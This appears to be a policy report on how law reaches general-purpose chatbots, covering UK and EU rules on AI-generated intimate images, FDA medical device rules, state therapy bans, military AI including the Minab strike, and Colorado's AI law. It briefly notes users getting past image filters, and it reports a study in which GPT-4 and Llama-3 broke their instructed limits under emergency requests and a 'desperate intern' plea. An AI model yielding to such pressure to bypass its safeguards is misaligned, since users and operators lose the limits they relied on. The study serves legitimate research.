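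The UK and the EU took very different amounts of time to act. The times in the table start from Ofcom's first contact with X, so they slightly understate the time since the first images appeared.

| Remedy | Start date | Time since 5 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | 6 February 2026 | One month |
| UK power to extend duties to all chatbots | 29 April 2026 | Nearly four months |
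| EU ban on AI systems that make such images | 2 December 2026 | Nearly eleven months |
| UK duties about illegal content for all chatbots | No date yet | At least eleven months |

The fastest remedy was an offence that applied to individuals. Among the new rules for companies that make general chatbots, the EU's came first, partly because European lawmakers wrote the prohibition and its start date into the law. UK lawmakers gave ministers the power to make rules and left the details for later. The UK's eventual rules could cover much that the EU prohibition does not, including terrorist material and fraud, such as a chatbot helping someone write a convincing scam.

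A ban is easiest to enforce against an app that advertises its ability to undress people. It is harder to enforce against a general image generator, whose provider may prohibit this use and block most requests for it while determined users still get around the filters. The authorities will have to decide what counts as adequate protection, because few companies could safely offer image generation if a single failure broke the law, and the ban would achieve little if any filter were enough. The ban is too new for anyone to know how strict they will be.

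### Objections to covering every chatbot

Simply adding chatbots to the Online Safety Act could produce rules that make little sense. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the lawyer Lauro Fava points out that lawmakers designed the Act for social media and search. He expects chatbots to need their own rules, which would further complicate a law that already covers at least 100,000 services. He prefers laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them.

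The objection is a good one for duties such as removal. Taking down a post stops other people from seeing it, but a chatbot's answer has already reached the only person who asked for it. A useful duty would require the company to test what its chatbot will produce and make it refuse illegal requests. Section 248 allows this because ministers can impose duties "similar" to the existing ones and need not copy them.

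Privacy is a more serious concern. Woodhouse notes that critics already argue the Act threatens privacy and free expression, and people tell chatbots things they would not post on social media. A chatbot has to process a request to answer it, so refusing to undress someone in a photograph requires no extra surveillance. Storing conversations for staff to review, or reporting users to the authorities, would be much more intrusive. Regulations could require chatbots to refuse all requests for illegal images but limit reporting to child sexual abuse material, which the new Act specifically mentions.

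Ministers' broad power to rewrite an Act of Parliament is also open to objection. The government argues in its memorandum that the power allows faster action than another bill would, and that Parliament will still debate and approve the regulations. The case for speed looks weaker after seven months without any regulations. But the government said it needed to consult and gather evidence before deciding on detailed duties, and rushed rules could easily have covered thousands of harmless services.

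The definition is broad enough that a bank's customer service bot and a museum's audio guide could both be AI services under section 248. The government says it may exempt some types of service or set thresholds. A threshold based on the number of users would spare most small companies, but it could also exempt an obscure website that people use specifically to make abusive images.

Exempting services according to what they can do would be safer. The bank's bot cannot edit photographs, so it needs no rules about sexual images, however many customers use it. Section 248 lets ministers limit regulation to content from particular tools or functions, and they could start with those that alter pictures of real people. They could add other duties once there was better evidence about the risks of text conversations. Many people would be affected either way, as Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now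 using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults at two thirds.

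## General-purpose chatbots that give medical advice

Chatbots also give advice in fields that have had strict rules for decades. In the United States, software sold to help diagnose heart attacks is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the company that sells it. A general-purpose chatbot can tell a user with chest pain the same thing even if the FDA has never examined the chatbot. The two are treated differently mainly because of what each supplier claims its product is for.

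US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use. A product, including software, is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The maker's claims are the most obvious evidence of that intent, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA may also consider the product's design, its distribution, and what the maker knows about how customers use it.

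EU device law similarly depends on intended purpose. According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a tool is a medical device if its supplier makes a specific medical claim and its algorithm gives advice relevant to diagnosing or treating a disease. Some chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice are already on the EU market, probably illegally. A general chatbot is much harder to classify as a medical device if its supplier makes no such claim, although a hospital that adopted one for diagnosis might take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act.

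Suppose a 58-year-old man has chest pain that spreads to his left arm, and four products could process his details. The first, second and fourth might all indicate that he could be having a heart attack and needs an ambulance.

| Product | What the supplier says it is for | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software that checks heart-test reports and blood results | Warning doctors of a possible heart attack | Device |
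| Phone app for patients | Telling people whether their chest pain is serious | Device |
| Reference software for doctors | Listing tests to consider for long-standing, stable chest pain, with the evidence for each | Not a device, if it meets four conditions |
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject, but not diagnosis | Unregulated in practice |

### Testing chatbots against the FDA's criteria

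In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep general-purpose models within the limits of unregulated decision support. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office. The instructions said that the tool had no FDA authorisation, so it must support a professional's judgement and never give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

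The researchers then asked each model for advice, first about preventive care and then about an emergency. The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They repeated the whole test with longer instructions containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

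| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of answers that resembled the output of a regulated device. Adding examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies, and Llama-3 did worse with examples after the intern's plea.

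The study does not show that GPT-4 was legally a device, since OpenAI did not intend it for this use. It also classified the models' output by legal category and did not measure how dangerous it was. A model that followed the instructions would have withheld the advice to give naloxone, the standard antidote, to someone dying of an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their list of examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke caused by bleeding worse.

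The researchers used versions of both models from May and October 2024, which are now several generations old. Newer tests mostly measure accuracy. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, examined how models judge a patient's urgency and choose a specialist and diagnosis. In 2026, *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested models on recordings of children's heartbeats. Neither study repeats the comparison with the FDA's criteria, which would take only 150 requests per model. Current models probably follow instructions better, so the old percentages are weak evidence of how they behave. The results are still a reason not to accept a supplier's written instructions as proof that its product stays out of scope.

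### An exemption for doctors but not for patients

Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, sets out four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
2. work from ordinary medical information, such as a single test result or a clinical guideline;
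3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it;
4. let the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

The new guidance relaxes the third condition, under which listing several options used to be safer than giving one. Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation can now avoid FDA enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still treats urgent decisions differently, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to rely on it. The FDA would leave alone a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history and blood results to predict future heart trouble, but the same program would be a device if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The emergency answers in the Weissman study would therefore still count as device-like.

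Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers gets no such exemption. Under the guidance, it meets the definition of a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions. Software that analyses a photograph for a medical purpose also fails the first condition, even if the photograph wasn't taken for that purpose, so a holiday photo of a suspicious mole could count as a medical image.

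Read literally, these rules count against a chatbot that tells a man with chest pain what to do. But the supplier can argue that the chatbot does not meet the definition of a device. If the company never intended it for diagnosis or treatment, it does not need the exemption.

Doctors also use these products. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, based on interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, describes participants asking language models for diagnoses they had not yet considered. A US company that advertised a chatbot for this purpose would have to meet all four conditions or go through FDA review, but doctors can use a general-purpose chatbot for the same purpose even if its company never advertised that use.

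### ChatGPT Health and what the FDA has left open

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask for help understanding test results or preparing for an appointment. OpenAI says that the product should support medical care, not replace it, and that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Two students argue in a piece published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, that the FDA should not have to accept the disclaimer. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and the students think many will use the new product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built in barriers to this use, they argue, the FDA can treat that as part of the design and infer that OpenAI intends the use.

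This last step goes too far. People can also type their symptoms into a search engine, and few would call that a medical device. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built the health product to work with a patient's own records. The FDA could also regulate ChatGPT Health without regulating the whole chatbot, since the agency already has a policy of assessing the medical functions of a multi-function product separately.

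In January, however, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies could offer software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation unless they claimed it was medical grade (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). In March he told Healthcare Brew (2026) that society had decided to accept the risk of occasional wrong medical answers from Google or ChatGPT. Neither interview created a legal rule, and Makary has since left. His successor has already disowned some policies that Makary announced in medical journals, although those concerned drug trials and treatments (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

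The January guidance leaves the matter unsettled and mentions AI only in passing. The FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A companion document keeps the policy of not regulating low-risk "general wellness" products, which gives suppliers a reason to describe a health chatbot as a guide to healthy living.

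#### The committee that set general chatbots aside

The FDA's advisers have discussed generative AI at length, but mostly in products that already count as medical devices. The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to consider chatbots for mental health. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none used generative AI for mental health.

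The FDA asked the committee about a series of hypothetical products, starting with a therapy chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. Members thought it could widen access to care but might miss signs that a patient was in danger. They therefore wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, and close monitoring after each update.

Members were much more worried about versions sold without a prescription. They saw the greatest risk in a hypothetical chatbot that would diagnose and treat several conditions by itself in people no doctor had assessed. They doubted that AI could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intentions. Several speakers pointed out that some people already use general chatbots in much this way, although those chatbots were outside the meeting's scope. Two researchers, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence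 that general models could reinforce delusions and that many chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed therapists.

Other speakers disagreed about where wellness ends. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, argued that such products were low-risk and needed no prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, replied in effect that the same person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This is a serious objection to any rule based on purpose, because a conversation can shift within a minute from the purpose the supplier originally set.

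In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Both criteria would suit a general chatbot well, but the framework is for devices, and the Chamber asked the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers held responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA received hundreds of comments and had made no final decision by early November.

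### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

States license doctors and therapists, so they can regulate the service without first deciding whether the software is a device. Illinois did this in August 2025 with a law that prohibits anyone from using AI to make therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administration and other support, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department, IDFPR. Fines can reach $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar ban earlier.

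The law applies to providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company cannot avoid it just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its marketing. But someone still has to decide when a conversation becomes therapy. A chatbot that listens to a user complain about work is probably not providing it, while one that takes a user through a course of treatment for panic attacks probably is. Many conversations fall between the two. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) notes that the law also exempts peer support and religious counselling. A supplier might describe a companion chatbot as a kind of peer to claim the peer support exemption.

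At the FDA's meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented a randomised trial in which Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. His team monitored the messages and stepped in when necessary. The Illinois ban might keep a tool like this from patients while doing little about a general chatbot whose supplier denies offering therapy. It also doesn't cover chatbot advice about physical symptoms such as chest pain.

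### Suing the company over its claims

Consumer protection law applies to almost any product, so it covers chatbots without mentioning them. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The same month, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took their concerns seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place.

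Florida's case also depends on the supplier's claims, but on claims about safety rather than intended use. A company protects itself under device law by stating that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, but a disclaimer may not protect it under a deceptive-marketing law if it made the chatbot sound safer than it was. Florida also relies on a ban on unfair practices, which could cover a dangerous design regardless of the advertising.

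EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a private suit against OpenAI by a man who nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but later dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and suggested specific drugs. He accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence. If the unlicensed-practice claim succeeded, OpenAI's health disclaimer would matter much less, because a court would judge what the chatbot did.

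Courts act after someone has been hurt, and each case concerns one company. A settlement might require OpenAI to test how ChatGPT responds to users who report chest pain, but its competitors would not have to do the same.

### Utah's supervised prescribing

Utah has shown how closely a state can supervise medical AI that performs a single task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular product for a limited time. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating the industry must also sign the agreement, and that for most pilots this agency is the professional licensing division.

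In a pilot that began in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. If the system approves a renewal, it sends the prescription directly to the patient's pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that the state loosens its supervision in stages. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe by itself. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

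The early stage gives the state a rough measure of safety. If an AI makes serious errors at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, so the later sampling is necessary.

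The calculation works only because the cases are alike. Reviewing 250 of a general chatbot's answers about chest pain would reveal little about its next answer, which might concern a child's fever. Utah can also attach conditions because Doctronic needs the state's permission to prescribe. The maker of a general chatbot needs no permission to answer questions, so no state office can attach conditions in the same way.

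The pilot is controversial despite close supervision. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The FDA's role is also unclear. According to Stinson's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), the agency has left Doctronic alone largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. That reason is weak, since the FDA's own guidance denies the doctors' exemption to software intended to replace a professional's judgement. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports the opposite worry about the August discussion paper, with lawyers questioning whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

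### Is a chatbot like a medical book?

Anyone may publish a book about heart disease or run a search engine that finds pages on it. Defenders of light regulation think chatbots should be just as free to answer medical questions. People who cannot afford a doctor, or cannot get an appointment for weeks, may gain most from the answers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green recalls that critics worried about patients diagnosing themselves when the health website WebMD appeared, but regulators did not treat it as a medical device.

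A chatbot's answer to a general question, such as what causes chest pain, is much like a page in a medical encyclopedia. The comparison works less well when a user gives his age, symptoms and test results and asks whether he needs an ambulance. With an encyclopedia, he has to apply the general facts to his own case, and he knows they weren't written about him. The chatbot applies them for him, and if it wrongly tells him to rest, he may stay at home because of that advice. Petrie-Flom's students add that the answer also depends on how well he describes his symptoms, and that people with little money have a strong incentive to believe reassuring news.

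A rule based on this difference would cover any software that takes a person's details and recommends what to do about their health, whatever the supplier claims about it. But that would include nearly every general chatbot, and requiring FDA approval for each illness would be unworkable. Many companies would make their chatbots refuse medical questions, and a man having a heart attack is worse off with a refusal than with advice to call an ambulance.

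*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, by the libertarian group Free the People, makes a stronger objection to the present law. A company can offer a general chatbot that is fairly good at medicine, but it takes a legal risk if it deliberately improves the chatbot's diagnoses and tells people so. Although the group wants less regulation and Petrie-Flom's students want more, both describe a test that rewards companies for disclaiming a use they know is common.

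Weissman and colleagues suggest two alternatives to approving each use separately. The FDA could create a category for general decision support, or it could assess the company instead of each product, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for advanced AI. Weissman's team warns that nobody yet knows how best to test a system with such a broad purpose, and that it is uncertain how much a company's approval would guarantee about its products.

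A more modest rule could start with emergencies. Companies would have to test how often their chatbots fail to tell people with symptoms of a heart attack, stroke or severe infection to seek urgent care, repeat the tests after major updates, and report serious harm. This would catch some of the most dangerous errors while still letting people ask about minor problems such as a sore knee, though it would not show that a chatbot gives good medical advice in general.

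## General-purpose models in military use

US medical device law doesn't cover most general chatbots because of how their suppliers describe them. The EU's AI Act excludes military AI because national governments wanted that, and armed forces follow other rules.

### What the European exclusions cover

*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as someone supplies or uses them "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.

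Many products have both civil and military uses, such as software that finds vehicles in satellite images. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the Act's military exclusion applies to these products.

| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the software to both an army and the police | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
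| An army lends its military version to a flood-relief agency | Yes, and the agency must make sure that it complies |
| An army buys the civilian version and uses it to find tanks | Not to that use |

The exclusion also mentions only systems, not models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore still has duties for that model, even if an army is one of its customers. Through those duties, the AI Office could learn how capable the model is, but little about what the army does with it. The wording is less clear about a model trained solely for an army. The Commission would probably not regulate such a model, because the same paragraph protects national powers over national security.

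The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 with a similar exemption. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

### Why governments wanted them

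The legal reason for the EU AI Act's military exemption is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so a detailed EU law on military AI would invite a legal challenge. Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That law already governs attacks, regardless of the technology used. For example, it requires commanders to do everything feasible to check that a target is military.

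Secrecy is a practical reason to exempt military systems from the Act. The Act relies on technical documentation, incident reports and a database of high-risk systems, and an enemy could learn from any of these how to deceive a targeting system.

These reasons are strong for weapons but weaker for domestic surveillance. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. The Act's exclusion also covers private companies, so it may conflict with that ruling. The article warns that governments could stretch "national security" to cover border management, since the court's definitions of national and public security overlap heavily.

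Other laws limit the harm from the exclusion. Data protection law still applies if an agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider collected, and European states remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. According to the article, it is also doubtful that many companies will find it profitable to build a separate system just to avoid the Act. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* reaches a similar view from the military side, describing the boundaries of such exclusions as porous at best because the technology has both civil and military uses.

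### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has no general AI statute, and so no military exemption from one. The Defense Department has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive binds only that department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

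The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has switched it on. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief.

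Suppose a program scans drone footage, marks a truck as a likely missile launcher, ranks it third on a list of ten targets and sends the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each target. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a lawyer would first ask whether the program is a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to operate them. A program that serves a single missile battery fits that definition fairly well. A program that collects intelligence for every branch of the armed forces looks more like an office tool, even if it mostly produces targets.

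If the program does count, the officer's approval makes it semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

| How the Pentagon classifies the program | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Not a weapon system | Nothing |
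| Semi-autonomous weapon system, or part of one | Realistic testing, a clear interface, trained operators and a legal review |
| Autonomous weapon system | All of this, plus approval by three senior officials before development and again before use, with some exemptions |

The senior officials must verify, among other things, that someone is monitoring changes in the system's "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. The directive's general testing rules require monitoring the system's design and operating environment but do not mention data inputs. A program that only proposes targets is therefore not subject to the check most relevant to stale intelligence.

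CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, even though the software directing them increasingly makes the important choices. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, capable of selecting and engaging targets without a human. This would close the first gap but not clearly the second, because a program that must wait for an officer's approval still does not engage anything by itself. Much would depend on the word "capable" because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes, the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they could operate autonomously.

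The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for them. A general-purpose model has no such uses until someone builds it into a product. The Pentagon could test the finished targeting program, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer supplied a new model.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

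The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps the US military choose targets. Bondar and Mande write that the Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

#### What is established

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

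#### What the press has reported

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. News reports say Maven was running Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, reported that a US strike had killed at least 123 children at an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats Bloomberg's account of the causes, which included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also blames the software, but the article's summary lists it as one of several factors. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence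 review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

#### What the companies say

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

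These statements and the reported findings could all be true. A program can work as designed and still propose a school as a target if its records show a military building there. An officer who checks the proposal against the same outdated records will probably approve it. Human approval protects civilians only if the officer has other information or enough time to look for it.

The number of strikes is not enough to work out how much time people had for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each could spend nearly half an hour on a target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets months before. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

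The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. The Cove, an Australian Army website, collects comparable phrases from allies, such as the UK's "appropriate human oversight", and these set no minimum time either.

### A developer's terms in place of a statute

No US statute sets specific limits on military use of general-purpose models, so a developer's contract may contain the only limits from outside the government. Anthropic's terms included safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented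 coercive actions" against the company.

Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows such weapons after senior review. But neither would have stopped Maven from proposing targets to an officer, because both apply only when no human chooses the target. In the same weeks that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about fully autonomous weapons, the military was reportedly using Claude in a war, with human approval.

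The Pentagon makes a serious argument that voters can remove a government but not a software company's board, and that soldiers would be in danger if a supplier could switch off their tools during a battle. Bondar and Mande likewise want the government to own the software that directs its drones, so that a chief executive's decisions cannot affect it.

President Trump acted on this concern on 5 June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the new policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule also covers subcontractors, so it can apply to a developer whose model is part of another company's product.

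A supplier's power to switch off a system is different from a term that forbids certain uses. A company can promise never to interfere with a system in operation and still refuse to sell it for autonomous weapons. The memorandum's rule on disabling systems covers only the power to switch them off, while the "any lawful use" policy removes the terms that restrict use. Where no statute forbids a use, whether it is lawful depends largely on the government's own policies and on the law of war.

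Terms of use were a poor substitute for a statute even before the dispute. A developer can rewrite them or lose the contract to a competitor with looser terms, and the people most affected have no right to enforce them. The developer may also not know about a breach, as Amodei's answer about Minab suggests. Anthropic is not the only supplier either. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government disclosed the military's use of Grok for strikes on Iran in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres.

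### A different regime that outsiders cannot inspect

The EU AI Act deliberately excludes military use, which leaves weapons to be governed by the law of war. That law applied to the attack on Minab whether an officer chose the target from a paper map or from a list that Claude had helped to write. Extending the AI Act to military use would not have made the attack any more unlawful.

The main weakness is that outsiders cannot see whether the military follows its own rules. The law of war relies heavily on armed forces to investigate themselves, but nine months after the strike the Pentagon had published nothing. Its reviews under the directive are just as hard to check. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

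*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. The directive requires weapons with AI to be consistent with that plan. The audit also shows that an independent body can examine military AI and publish its conclusions without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

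The directive also has a gap in scope, because the Pentagon can treat software that proposes targets as something other than a weapon system, and the directive then places no requirements on it. Any rule about weapons will keep missing programs that influence an attack without firing anything, and general-purpose models make such programs much easier to build.

The Pentagon could narrow the gap itself by updating the directive. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. A classified annex to the memorandum may also contain rules that the public cannot see.

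Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Another legislative text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive's senior review. That requirement would not apply to Maven if the Pentagon considers it semi-autonomous, because there would be no review to waive.

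Congress could instead ask how the Pentagon has classified each targeting program, and why. The directive already requires officials to document their reasons for deciding that a weapon is semi-autonomous, so they would only have to hand over that record. The directive requires no such record for a program that they do not consider a weapon system, so Congress would have to require one.

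## Colorado's broad AI law and the case for narrower scope

The Pentagon can keep a targeting program outside its directive by deciding that the program is not a weapon system. Colorado's legislators tried to make their AI law harder to avoid in this way. In May 2024 they passed one law covering AI in eight fields, from hiring to health care. It applied to any system that had enough influence on an important decision about someone. Two years later, before anyone had enforced it, they replaced it with a law that requires much less of companies.

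### What the 2024 act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, work, credit, housing, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. This included any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. Unlike New York City's rule, the act did not require the output to outweigh other factors.

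Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to:

- run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year;
- tell people about the system before the decision;
- give anyone they turned down the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

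The act also listed 18 excluded technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets, firewalls and AI-enabled video games. But each exclusion ended if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A system already had to do one of these things to be high-risk, so the list excluded nothing that the definition would have covered.

The last exclusion on the list covered technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language, if its supplier had a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. Most general chatbots have such a policy, but the exclusion ended as soon as someone relied on the chatbot for a consequential decision.

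Two other exclusions narrowed the law more because they depended on what a system was intended to do. One covered systems meant for narrow procedural tasks, and the other covered systems meant to look for patterns in past decisions but not to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review.

### A landlord who screens tenants with a chatbot

A Denver landlord with 30 apartments might paste 40 rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to pick the five best. Under the 2024 act, this use would have made the chatbot a high-risk system and the landlord its deployer, regardless of the supplier's policy.

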